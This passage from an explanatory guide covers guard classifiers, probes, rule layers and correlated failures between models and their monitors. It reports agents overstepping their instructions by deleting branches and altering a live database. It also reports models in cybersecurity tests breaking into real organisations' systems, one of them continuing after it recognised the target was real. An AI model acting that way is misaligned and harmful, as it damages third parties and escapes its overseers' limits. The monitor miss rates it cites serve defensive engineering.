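None of these rules would catch the sentence about the missed dose. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published two papers on guard models that classify text by its meaning. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers screen conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but a pharmacy could use the same method to detect private information.

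Developers begin with a constitution, a plain-language list of what is allowed and forbidden. A language model uses it to generate example conversations of both kinds, and the developers train a classifier on them. The pharmacy's constitution might let the agent give a courier an address but forbid any mention of the customer's health. The examples would word the same disclosure in many ways, so that the classifier does not depend on particular words.

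The developers then set the threshold. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) set it so that the main classifier would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection. As with the image monitors, this rate does not show how many harmful cases the classifier misses.

A guard model can screen the user's request, the model's answer or both. Cunningham and colleagues use a classifier that reads the answer together with the request, because an answer can be hard to interpret alone. The classifier checks the answer in batches as the model writes and can stop the model partway through. An e-mail is simpler to screen because the software can hold the finished draft until the classifier has read all of it.

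Running a second language model on every conversation takes a lot of computation. Cunningham and colleagues therefore screen all traffic with a linear probe, which calculates a weighted sum of internal values that the monitored model has already produced, so it adds very little work. For one open model with 27 billion parameters, they estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token (a word or part of a word). A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

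The probe is difficult to train because each example has one label for the whole conversation, but the probe must give a score after every token. If a harmful conversation opens with harmless sentences, ordinary training pushes the probe to treat those sentences as suspicious too. The researchers average the scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word has little effect, and then weight each position by *e* raised to its average score. If three positions have averages of −3, −2 and 4, their weights are in the ratio 0.05 : 0.14 : 54.6. The last position gets more than 99% of the weight, so the harmless opening barely affects the training.

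If the probe's score exceeds a threshold, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, scores the conversation too. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. For example, if the probe's score is 2 and the classifier's is −3, the final score is 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25. With a final threshold of 0, the system would let the conversation continue even though the probe flagged it.

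The paper compares four designs. Anthropic measured detection by having testers search for serious failures, meaning ways to get detailed answers to most of a set of forbidden questions.

| Design | Serious failures per million attempts | Share of real traffic refused | Computing cost relative to the older design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, with separate input and output classifiers | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100% |
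| One classifier that reads request and answer together | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150% |
| A small classifier, then a larger one | 8.8 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| A probe, then a classifier | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The clearest improvement is the reduction in computing. In a month-long trial on real traffic that ended on 1 January 2026, the probe passed only about 5.5% of conversations to the more compute-intensive classifier. The evidence on detection is weaker, because the last row is based on a single failure in about 198,000 attempts, and the true failure rate could be several times higher.

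The size of the improvement in refusals depends on which figures are compared. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the first paper, reported that its classifiers increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points and computing by 23.7%. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% with that 0.38%, which suggests a large drop, but the earlier figure represents only about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations. In their own table, the older design had a refusal rate of 0.073%, and two of the intermediate designs refused less than the final one. None of these figures is strictly a rate of false refusals, because some of the refused conversations may have been harmful.

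A pharmacy should not expect such low rates. Requests for help with weapons are rare and differ from most conversations, whereas nearly every e-mail from a pharmacy contains something personal. The classifier would have to judge whether each detail should go to that recipient, and the pharmacy would need to measure the classifier's errors on its own messages.

### Layering rules and a classifier

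Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has an "auto mode" that combines rules with a classifier that judges actions. Anthropic introduced it as a compromise between asking the user to approve each step and having no checks. Anthropic has recorded incidents in which one agent deleted remote branches of a code project after misinterpreting an instruction, and another tried to change the structure of a live database.

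*Claude Code Auto Mode*, an independent description of the feature, gives the order of the checks. Explicit rules allow or deny some actions immediately. The software then approves read-only actions and edits to files in the project's folder. Everything else goes to the classifier. The classifier does not receive the agent's explanations, so a persuasive justification can't affect its decision.

According to gu-log (2026), a technology blog that relays Anthropic's results, the complete system wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial data leaks. The classifier works in two stages. The first alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions but missed only 1.8% of the leaks. The second stage removes most false alarms but also increases misses, as happens whenever two monitors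 must both flag an action before it is blocked.

The classifier's miss rate of 17% should be judged against the alternative, which was a person clicking "approve". Hyrax's *Claude Code Goes Auto-Default Aug 14* (2026) reports an Anthropic study in which 1,053 paid testers worked with an agent whose commands included some deliberately dangerous ones. The testers caught 13.6% of these, and the classifier caught 89%. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team subscribers, as it announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

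The pharmacy's software should apply the rules first and send only the remaining e-mails to the classifier. The rules can refuse a credit of £80 or an e-mail to an unknown address without running the classifier. If the agent takes 10,000 legitimate actions a day, including 1,000 e-mails, a classifier with a false alarm rate of 0.4% would hold up about 40 actions a day if it checked everything, but only about 4 if it checked just the e-mails.

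Permission from one layer must not bypass the checks in another. A rule that approves the courier as a recipient should not exempt the message from the content check. Claude Code drops very broad "allow" rules when the user turns on auto mode, since these would bypass the classifier. *Agentao* (2026), a design for agent software, applies its fixed safety checks before the user's own rules, so that a general permission cannot override a specific prohibition. Its rules can allow an action, deny it or refer it to a person.

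In *ActGov* (2026), a language model supplies limited facts about a proposed action, such as where one of its arguments came from, and written rules make the decision, as in Yang and Wang's pedestrian monitor. The pharmacy could use a classifier to label e-mails that contain health information, and a rule to block any e-mail with that label unless the recipient is the customer or the pharmacist.

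### Letting a language model draft the rules

Writing rules by hand is slow, and most companies already have a written policy. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) describe a system from their company, Corners, that turns such a policy into rules. A language model drafts the rules, but ordinary code checks and enforces them.

The system splits the policy into clauses. For each clause, the language model chooses a condition from a fixed list prepared by people and names the tools the rule should guard. It does this five times because its answers vary. Code tests whether each draft rule can work with the available tools, repairs or rejects the faulty ones, and keeps the rules that most attempts produced. While the agent is working, evaluating the rules takes microseconds and doesn't require a language model.

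Testing drafts for faults is important because a rule can name real tools and still not work properly. From the clause "authenticate the user before any action", the model drafted a rule that blocked every tool until the user had proved their identity. That included the two tools that look up the user's identity, so no conversation could have got past the first step. The system repaired the rule by exempting those tools. Faults of this kind affected 37% of the drafts for an airline policy and 13% for a retail policy. Repairs, rejections and the removal of duplicates reduced 79 airline drafts to 10 rules and 53 retail drafts to 5.

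Yu and colleagues tested the rules on the airline and retail tasks in τ²-bench. They counted violations with a separate set of human-written rules, so that the rules being tested were not used to evaluate themselves.

| | Airline, no rules | Airline, drafted rules | Retail, no rules | Retail, drafted rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database changes made | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
| Share that broke the policy | 66.3% | 2.6% | 30.8% | 6.9% |
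| Tasks completed | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |

Many violations were changes the customer had not confirmed. If one confirmation may cover several changes announced together, the shares without rules fall to 36.8% and 13.6%, so the benefit of the rules is smaller but still large. The airline agent made far fewer changes with the rules, yet it completed at least as many tasks. The differences in completed tasks could be due to chance, although the airline agent succeeded more consistently over repeated attempts.

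A language model can still introduce errors into such a system, for example by reversing the meaning of a clause. A telephone company's policy told staff to check that a bill was overdue before asking for payment, but the drafted rule banned payment requests when a bill *was* overdue. The rule passed the structural tests because it named real tools and could run. Yu and colleagues found the error by replaying the rules on recordings of successful conversations, where the rule blocked 47 of 49 legitimate requests.

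The model can also leave out a rule, or a tool that a rule should guard. Of the 40 violations that remained in the retail tests, 21 were breaches of two clauses that had no rule in the finished set. Another 14 broke the clause that requires the customer's confirmation. The system had a rule for that clause but had not attached it to the tool that changes a customer's address, and 9 of the 14 were calls to that tool. The same gap at the pharmacy could send medicine to the wrong house. A person should therefore compare the finished rules with the policy clause by clause, and check which tools each rule guards.

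AgentSpec had reported similar problems with rules drafted by OpenAI's o1 model. The rules caught 87% of risky programs in a test, but one covered only the sensitive files named in its examples. Another, meant to prevent spills, banned a household robot from pouring anything, including water onto a houseplant.

Even a perfect set of these rules would cover only the agent's tool use. Yu and colleagues exclude policies about what an agent may say, so the pharmacy would still need a guard model for its e-mails.

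### How rules and classifiers fail

Classifiers sometimes get simple facts wrong. Yu and colleagues audited their violation counts by asking Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge 160 database changes. When given the same clauses to apply, the model disagreed with the written rules on 77 of them. Most of the disagreements were about how to interpret the policy, but in 30 the record showed that the model was wrong. In four cases it said a booking made 23 hours earlier was outside the 24-hour cancellation period. Code that compares two times does not make that error, so rules should check dates, amounts and permissions even when a classifier could attempt to.

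A classifier's performance can also change greatly with the task and the wording of the instructions. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a test with 128 scenarios based on routine jobs such as restarting a service. The scenarios varied in how specific the instructions were, how much the action could affect and how risky it was. The system missed 115 of 142 unsafe actions, or 81%, compared with 17% in Anthropic's own test. It also blocked 20% of safe actions.

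The published rates imply that earlier layers approved 51 of the 115 missed actions before they reached the classifier. The classifier missed 64 (70%) of the 91 unsafe actions it did examine. Another language model, with some human checking, decided which actions were unsafe, and a different evaluator might have judged some of them differently. Still, the gap between 17% and 70% is a good reason not to rely on a miss rate measured on someone else's examples. If the guard model is a language model, it may make some of the same errors as the agent.

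Rules fail differently, because they miss whatever they do not list. Suppose the pharmacy checks e-mails to the courier but forgets that the courier can also read the "delivery notes" field in the database. The agent could write "she can't miss another dose" there, and neither the e-mail rule nor the guard model would check it. It is safer to block every tool and field that no rule explicitly permits. An omission then causes a false alarm, which someone will notice, rather than an unnoticed disclosure.

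A correct rule also needs correct settings. For example, Claude Code's classifier initially treats only the current project and its linked repositories as trusted. Anthropic tells organisations to list their other trusted systems so that the classifier stops blocking routine work, but listing too many reduces protection.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a more serious configuration failure. The company was testing its models' hacking skills on practice networks run by an outside firm, Irregular. The prompt told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the test machines were connected to the internet. In six runs, models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations.

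The earliest incidents dated from April 2026, but Anthropic discovered them only in July, when a similar disclosure by OpenAI prompted it to review 141,006 test runs. The two affected organisations it had managed to contact had not noticed anything.

The sentence in the prompt described a boundary but did not enforce it. A block on outside connections would have been a simple rule, but neither company had confirmed that one was in place. Anthropic had left off its usual classifiers and monitoring to measure what the models could do, so there was no second layer. Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked this behaviour, but it reports no test of that claim.

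The models' own judgement was not a dependable substitute. One model recognised that it had reached a real system and carried on. Another suspected this but then convinced itself otherwise. Only the newest model stopped when it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from three incidents.

Anthropic says that checking every path to the internet before a test and watching the logs while it runs could have exposed the problem sooner. Before the pharmacy puts its agent into service, staff can similarly have the agent's software request an e-mail to an unlisted address they control and a credit of £51, then confirm that both requests are refused. They should repeat the test whenever someone changes the tools, permissions or list of approved recipients.

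## Why a monitor that shares the model's weaknesses fails with it

On 4 June 1996 the European rocket Ariane 5 veered off course on its first flight and broke up about 39 seconds after engine ignition. It carried two inertial reference systems, which measure a rocket's orientation and movement, one active and the other running in parallel as a backup. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) found that the backup failed first and the active unit failed about 0.05 seconds later, for the same reason.

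The two units had identical hardware and software, and the software came almost unchanged from the older Ariane 4. One calculation, which had no use after lift-off, converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, a format that cannot hold values above 32,767. The number always stayed within that limit on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, so the number exceeded the limit in both units and both shut down. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data, and the rocket swivelled its nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.

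A second copy protects well against wear, because two units rarely wear out at the same moment. Eckhardt and colleagues point out in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* that this reasoning does not carry over directly to design faults in software, which every copy shares. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board found that the programme's engineers had planned only for random hardware failures.

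A monitor may use the same camera as the model it watches, learn from the same images or be designed by engineers with the same misconception. Inputs that defeat the model may then defeat the monitor too.

### The chance that an error gets through

An error gets through when the model makes it and the monitor misses it:

*chance of an uncaught error = chance that the model errs × conditional miss rate*

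The residual hazard is the model's error rate multiplied by the monitor's miss rate on the inputs that the model gets wrong. Teams often measure an easier miss rate, such as the share of artificially fogged images that the monitor misses, and assume that it also holds for the model's errors. This amounts to assuming that the monitor's misses are statistically independent of the model's errors.

Suppose the model errs on 1% of inputs and the monitor misses 5% of test cases. If the two are independent, the chance of an uncaught error is 0.01 × 0.05, or 0.05%. If the monitor actually misses 60% of the inputs that the model gets wrong, the chance is 0.01 × 0.6, or 0.6%. In a million inputs, that means 6,000 uncaught errors instead of 500, twelve times as many.

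The same monitor can catch most of a model's errors or miss most of them, depending on how often those errors fall in its blind spots. For example, a monitor might be unable to recognise an error on 500 of 10,000 inputs, while the model errs on 100 of the 10,000. If the model's errors are unrelated to the monitor's blind spots, the monitor will miss about 5 of them, but if dim light impairs both the model and the monitor, it might miss 60. The model's error rate of 1% and the monitor's blind-spot rate of 5% are compatible with the monitor missing anywhere from none of the errors to all 100.

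### Why separately built components fail together

Software engineers met this problem in N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system takes the majority answer. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed mathematically why such programs can fail together, although advocates of the method had expected teams who did not communicate to make unrelated mistakes.

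Competent teams might write many different programs for the same task. The difficulty of an input x, written θ(x), is the share of all these possible programs that fail on x. If two programs are picked at random, the chance that both fail on x is θ(x)², because the teams that wrote them had no contact.

To get the chance that both fail on a randomly chosen input, average θ(x)² over all the inputs. The average of a squared quantity equals the square of its average plus its variance, which measures how much the quantity varies:

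*E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)*

Here E means the average over inputs. The first term on the right is how often the programs would fail together if their failures were independent. The second term is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult. So if some inputs are harder than others, even programs written in complete isolation will, on average, fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

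Suppose 90% of inputs are easy, with a failure chance of 0.001, and 10% are hard, with a failure chance of 0.1. The average failure chance is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0109. If failures were independent, two such components would fail together with probability 0.0109², or about 0.000119. The true probability is 0.9 × 0.001² + 0.1 × 0.1², or about 0.001001, which is 8.4 times as high.

This happens because a failure is evidence that the input is hard. About 92% of a component's failures occur on hard inputs (0.01 out of 0.0109). So when the first component fails, the second is usually facing a hard input, and its chance of failing rises from 1.1% to 9.2%.

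In the extreme case, all programs fail on the same inputs. Then θ, the share of programs that fail on a given input, is always 0 or 1, and a second program adds no protection because it fails whenever the first does. A majority vote can even be worse than a single program. On an input where 60% of programs fail, at least two out of three randomly chosen programs will fail 64.8% of the time. Eckhardt and Lee therefore give a condition for when several versions are better than one. A monitor only rejects outputs, so adding one cannot make uncaught errors more common in this way, though it can add false alarms.

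### Components with different weak spots

Eckhardt and Lee's two programs come from the same imaginary pool, so the same inputs are hard for both. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let each component come from a different pool, built by a different method. Each input now has two difficulties, θA for the first method and θB for the second. On a given input both components fail with probability θA × θB, and averaging over inputs gives:

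*E[θA × θB] = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)*

The last term, the covariance, is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other. Unlike a variance, it can also be negative, which happens when each method tends to be weak where the other is strong. The two components then fail together less often than independence predicts.

Suppose that 10% of inputs are still hard for each component in the earlier example, with the same failure chances, but that the two sets of hard inputs may now differ.

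| Inputs that are hard for both | Joint failures per million inputs | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (the same hard inputs) | 1,001 | 8.4 times as many |
| 5% | 511 | 4.3 times as many |
| 1% | 119 | The same |
| None | 21 | About one sixth as many |

Each component has an average failure chance of 0.0109 in every row, so testing them separately would not show which row applies. The components are independent in the third row, where they still share a tenth of their hard inputs by chance.

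The formula applies to a model and its monitor if "failure" for the monitor means missing the model's error. A camera-based model and a camera-based monitor may both do badly in the dark. A laser scanner supplies its own light, so darkness affects it much less, but it may have trouble with glass. A monitor that uses the scanner could have a lower miss rate on the camera-based model's errors than on other test cases.

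Pairs of monitors have the same problem. In the earlier example, a rule that catches 60% of errors and a detector that catches 80% together catch 92% if their alarms are independent. If the rule misses every error that the detector misses, the pair catches only 80%, no more than the detector alone. Together they catch every error only if they never miss the same one.

Testing can also make two components more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each version of a program more reliable but may make the versions less diverse. If engineers use the same test images to fix a model and its monitor, both components keep the faults that those images don't reveal.

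### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program for a simple anti-missile system that had to decide from radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor. They all worked from one specification, whose ambiguities had been removed during earlier use, and the researchers told them not to discuss the work with one another. Each program then had to pass its own set of 200 randomly generated tests, so that testing would not remove the same faults from all of them.

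The researchers ran the 27 programs on a million further tests and compared the results with those of another version that had already been run on several million tests. They counted a program as failing a test if any of its 241 results was wrong. Six programs never failed, and all but four succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests.

But in 1,255 tests at least two programs failed together, and in two of those tests eight failed. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would predict only about 127 tests with two or more failures. The observed number was about 100 standard deviations higher, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

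Some pairs were much worse than others. Program 8, from Virginia, failed 323 times. The table shows how well four of the Irvine programs would have worked as checks on it. If failures were independent, the two percentages in each row would be about equal.

| Checking program | Failure rate on all tests | Failure rate when program 8 failed |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 0.97% | 11% |
| 20 | 0.094% | 100% |
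| 12 | 0.043% | 0.3% |
| 25 | 0.0097% | 29% |

Program 22 would have been a better check on program 8 than program 25, even though program 22 was the least reliable of all 27 and failed about a hundred times as often as program 25. Program 20 failed every time program 8 did. These figures don't show whether two programs that failed together gave the same wrong answer. If their answers differed, a system that compared them would still have detected a problem.

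Many of the shared faults came from gaps in the students' understanding of mathematics. To decide whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can calculate the angle they form at one of the points. If they do, the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, depending on which point is in the middle, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. This fault made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program failed on all 37 of those tests too. About half of the faults found involved two or more programs. The faults found in just one program included ordinary slips, such as typing the wrong array index.

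Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this one problem. The programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. They concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than calculations based on independence suggest, not that it never works.

The experiment still drew strong criticism, mostly from Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and his former students. The critics called the programs poor, the testing inadequate and the task too small. Knight and Leveson answered in detail in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, about five years after they first presented the work. They replied that the students had tested their programs before the 200 acceptance tests, and that the average failure rate of 0.0007 was lower than in any of the critics' experiments that reported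 one. They added that the critics' own program, at 1,288 lines, was also tiny by industrial standards. Students wrote the programs in all of these experiments, including the critics'.

The critics reported finding very few identical faults in their own programs. Knight and Leveson answered that two quite different faults can make programs fail on the same input. Many of the coincident failures in their experiment came from faults that seemed unrelated. The critics had not tested whether failures were statistically independent, so their results did not contradict the experiment. In a separate NASA study, Eckhardt and colleagues ran 20 programs on 921,000 inputs and also rejected the hypothesis that failures were independent.

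Redundancy did help in both studies. According to the reply, the average failure rate in the Knight and Leveson experiment fell by a factor of about 17, from 0.0007 for a single program to 0.00004 for a majority vote among three. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have been about 0.000001. A designer who relied on that figure would have expected about one fortieth of the failures that occurred.

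Cost used to discourage people from writing several versions of a program. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) describes renewed interest in the idea now that language models can write programs cheaply. But programs written by the same model may well share its misconceptions, so their failures may not be independent. Only measurement can show how much the failures of AI systems overlap.

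Very low failure rates are impractical to measure, and Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the independence assumption at such rates. Critical aircraft systems are usually required to fail no more than once in a billion hours. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about three billion hours of testing without a failure, or some 340,000 years on one machine.

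### A monitor simple enough to be perfect

In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) found a case in which engineers can multiply two probabilities without assuming that failures are independent. The idea came from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim that it was free of faults. Regulators instead required it to fail no more than once in every 1,000 times the reactor must shut down. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so it might contain no design faults.

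Littlewood and Rushby call the complex system channel A and the simple one channel B. They describe the two with different kinds of probability:

- pA is the chance that channel A fails on a randomly chosen demand.
- pB is the chance that channel B is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail.

The second number, pB, is the probability that channel B has a fault, not its miss rate. If 100 teams built channel B by equally careful methods and pB were 0.01, 99 would produce a system that never fails, however long it operates, and one would produce a system with a fault.

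For both channels to fail on a demand, channel A must fail, channel B must be imperfect, and its fault must affect this particular demand. The probability is therefore a product of three factors:

*P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect, given that A fails) × P(B fails, given that A fails and B is imperfect)*

The third factor is the one that shared difficulty increases, because a demand that channel A fails on is probably a hard one. Littlewood and Rushby set this factor to 1, the worst possible value, which assumes that an imperfect channel B fails every time channel A does.

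Whether channel B has a fault doesn't depend on which demand arrives. If pA and pB are known, a failure of channel A provides no further information about whether channel B has a fault, so the second factor is pB. The chance that the whole system fails is then at most pA × pB.

With pA at 0.001 and pB at 0.01, the bound is 0.00001, or one failure in 100,000 demands. This is an average over the systems that might have been built. If the real channel B has a fault, which the system's owner doesn't know, the bound for that system is only one in 1,000.

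### What the proof assumes

The proof treats pA and pB as known, but in practice assessors must estimate them. Random testing can support a value of pA down to about 0.0001 if the tests represent real use, a condition that is hard to meet for an AI model whose surroundings change after release. Assessors must judge pB from how simple the channel is, what its developers have proved about it, and whether it has passed every test. Littlewood and Rushby consider values of pB from 0.01 to 0.0001 credible, but admit that nobody has experience making such estimates.

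An assessor's estimates may also depend on each other. If channel A fails in testing because its developers misread the requirements, the developers of channel B may have misread them too. Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by adding a term C, the probability of some fault that affects both channels. They assume that such a fault would make the system fail every time. The bound becomes approximately:

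*C + pA × pB*

They suggest 0.00001 as a cautious value for C, which in the example raises the bound from 0.00001 to 0.00002. Suppose the developers then improve both channels until pA and pB are each 0.0001. Their product falls to one in 100 million, but the bound falls only to about one in 100,000, because C has not changed.

Littlewood and Povyakalo, in *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*, take an approach that needs no such term. An assessor who is 95% confident that pA is below 0.0001 and 90% confident that pB is below 0.0001 can be at least 85% confident that the system's failure chance is below one in 100 million, because the doubts of 5% and 10% add up to 15%. But a 15% doubt is large for a claim that strong, and the method does not show how bad the system might be if the claim is false.

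Littlewood and Rushby also adapt the proof to a monitor that watches a working system and raises an alarm. The rate of uncaught failures is then at most the working system's failure rate times the probability that the monitor is imperfect, plus the rate of failures caused by anything they share, such as a sensor. Suppose a car's model fails dangerously once in 1,000 hours, the monitor has a 0.001 chance of being imperfect, and their shared camera misleads both once in 100,000 hours. In a million hours, the bound then allows one uncaught failure from the first term and ten from the camera. Giving the monitor its own sensor would therefore help far more than verifying its software further.

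This argument favours simple rules. The stopping-distance rule needs only a few lines of code, and engineers can prove that the code implements the formula. A learned detector that misses 5% of its test cases is certainly imperfect, so its pB is 1 and the bound is just pA, the same as with no monitor. The detector may still catch most of the model's errors, and more of them than a narrow rule would, but the bound doesn't reflect this. The detector's designers have to show it by measuring the conditional miss rate on the model's actual errors.

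### When the rule itself is wrong

Rushby explains in *Reliability of Monitored Systems* that perfection in this sense has to be judged against the safety claims for the whole system, because even code that matches its specification may be wrong if the specification is flawed.

Littlewood and Rushby add that a rule may identify a danger well in some situations and badly in others. Its accuracy must then be treated as reliability, measured case by case, and the multiplication no longer applies. Suppose flawless code implements a rule against flickering detections, but only 40% of the model's dangerous errors cause flicker, so the monitor misses the other 60%. If the model makes a dangerous error on 1% of inputs, the chance of an uncaught error is again 0.6%, and further verification of the code cannot reduce it.

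The Ariane units had a rule of this kind. The specification required each unit to stop its processor whenever the software reported an exception, such as a number too large for its format. That made sense if the cause was broken hardware and a healthy backup was available. On the first flight both units followed the rule correctly, and the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board concluded that the rule had switched off two healthy units. The board suggested that the units could have kept sending their best estimates instead.

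An Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in February 2005 had a similar problem. Two of its engines stopped for lack of fuel although there was plenty in other tanks. Two computers controlled the pumps that moved fuel between tanks, and the system used whichever it rated healthier. The one it chose was calculating the right commands but could not send them. A separate unit monitored the fuel level, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored that unit's alarm unless both control computers had failed. The crew landed safely at Amsterdam.

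Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers suppressed the alarm to avoid false warnings. This made the monitor depend on the system it was supposed to check. Low fuel in the engine tanks was also a poor sign of a faulty fuel system because it appeared late. Littlewood and Rushby suggest monitoring how the fuel is distributed among the tanks, which would have revealed the problem much earlier in the flight and probably caused few false alarms.

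On American Airlines Flight 903 in May 1997, a badly chosen rule made an emergency worse. A monitor on the Airbus A300 checked whether data from the aircraft's internal network was physically plausible, and treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign that the network had failed. The aircraft had stalled and really was rolling that fast, so the monitor reset the network, which blanked the pilots' displays while they were trying to recover. Littlewood and Rushby doubt that anyone could have written a much better rule with the data available, and conclude that the designers should probably have changed the network instead of adding a monitor.

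## Making the monitor independent in technology, specification and design

Suppose a car detects pedestrians with a neural network that processes images from a forward camera. Its monitor is a second network that processes the same images and estimates whether the first has missed anyone. The same team trained both networks on the same labelled street scenes. Low sun in the lens, a gap in the training images or a faulty software update could then make both fail at once.

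Engineers can separate a monitor from its model in technology, specification and design. Technology covers the algorithm, sensors, hardware and software libraries. Specification covers what the monitor checks, and design covers the team, data, tools and update process behind it. Each kind of separation removes different shared causes of failure, so a monitor with its own sensor can still fail together with the model if both rely on the same mistaken requirement. These forms of engineering independence should make the monitor and model fail together less often, but they don't prove that the failures are statistically independent.

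### Technology

The choice of sensor matters most when the input is bad, because no algorithm can find a pedestrian whom glare has erased from the image. Glare affects a laser scanner much less. A second camera beside the first would protect against a broken cable but not against glare from a low sun.

A monitor that uses a different algorithm from the model avoids the weaknesses of the model's method. A slight change to an image may fool both of two neural networks, but it does not affect a rule that compares a laser's distance reading with the stopping distance.

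Ferreira and colleagues point out that a backup sensor does not help when familiar objects look different, as when a detector trained in summer has to recognize pedestrians in winter clothes. They suggest relying on features that vary less, such as a face instead of a whole body. Their warning applies to a sensor that feeds another classifier trained on similar examples, but a laser that only measures distance would still detect that something is in the road.

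Shared hardware and libraries are easier to overlook. If the detector and monitor networks run on one processor, a crash stops both. A crowded street may also give the detector so much work that the monitor runs too late. If a shared library crops the edge of every image, both networks would miss a person stepping off the kerb there. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend giving the monitor a separate computer and a different type of input data, and they warn about outside services that both components use, such as GPS.

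They also calculate how much independence improves detection. If five sensors each detect 90% of objects and fail independently, a majority vote detects 99.1%. But suppose 5% of objects are of a kind absent from all five systems' training data, and all five miss them. If each sensor still detects 90% overall, the vote detects only 94.9%, so it misses about six times as many objects.

According to Bloomfield and colleagues, rain is less of a problem for a vote among sensors than an unfamiliar object is. Rain makes every sensor worse, but the errors are unlikely to be consistent, so the sensors disagree and the system can detect the problem. When an object is missing from the training data, the sensors may all make the same mistake.

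### Specification

The monitor in the example has the same task as the model, locating pedestrians, so it depends on the same definition of a pedestrian. If the people who labelled the training images marked anyone pushing a bicycle as a cyclist, both networks learned to leave such people out, and the monitor will not catch the model's omission.

The monitor could instead check a safety property, for example that no solid object in the car's path is closer than the stopping distance. This rule needs no definition of a pedestrian, so a labelling mistake can't affect it. Sha's sorting example has the same advantage, because checking that a list is in order uses none of the steps that sorted it.

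The property that the monitor checks has to come from the hazard, not from the model's own categories. The pedestrian rule that Yang and Wang tested relied on the network's labels, so it missed the two pedestrians that the network had mislabelled.

A simpler property covers less. The distance rule doesn't detect that the car is about to run a red light, and it may brake for steam rising from a drain. It can also repeat a mistake from the hazard analysis. If the analysts assumed that nobody crosses a certain road, the engineers may have left that road out of the requirements for both components.

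### Design

Separate teams make it less likely that one misunderstanding ends up in both components, though the 27 student programs showed that people with similar training make similar mistakes. Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, consider systems that rely on several learned components instead of a monitor. They would want at least three components that differ either in model type, training data and development team, or in the kind of input they take.

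Using different data for the monitor means collecting it separately, not just drawing another random sample of the same images. The monitor's images could come from other cities and seasons, with labels from another company. Even then, both teams might start from the same publicly available network and inherit its weaknesses. If both teams also test in a simulator that makes glare too weak, both components may pass and still fail in real glare.

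Updates can undo the monitor's independence after release. A single faulty update can disable both the model and the monitor, so a manufacturer can update them at different times. Who controls the monitor's threshold should also matter, because a team responsible for a smooth ride may gradually weaken the monitor in response to complaints about unnecessary braking.

### How to carry out a dependent-failure analysis

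Engineers search for shared causes with a dependent-failure analysis. It looks for common-cause failures, in which one event defeats both components, and cascading failures, in which one component's failure brings down the other. The procedure has four steps:

1. List everything the model and the monitor share, including data, people and tools.
2. For each item, ask what single fault would defeat both.
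3. Separate the item, or justify leaving it shared.
4. Repeat the analysis after every update.

For the pedestrian detector and its learned monitor, part of the result might look like this:

| Shared item | Fault that defeats both | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Low sun hides a pedestrian | Give the monitor a laser scanner |
| Training images | They include nobody in a wheelchair | Use a distance rule, which needs no training images |
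| Definition of a pedestrian | Labels treat people pushing bicycles as cyclists | Check for any solid object |
| Processor | A crash stops both | Move the monitor to its own computer |
| Power supply | Both lose power | Keep it shared, but have a separately powered brake controller stop the car if the monitor's signal disappears |
| Update process | One faulty release disables both | Update them separately and test the alarm before driving |
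| Weather | Thick fog degrades camera and laser | Keep the car off the road in thick fog |

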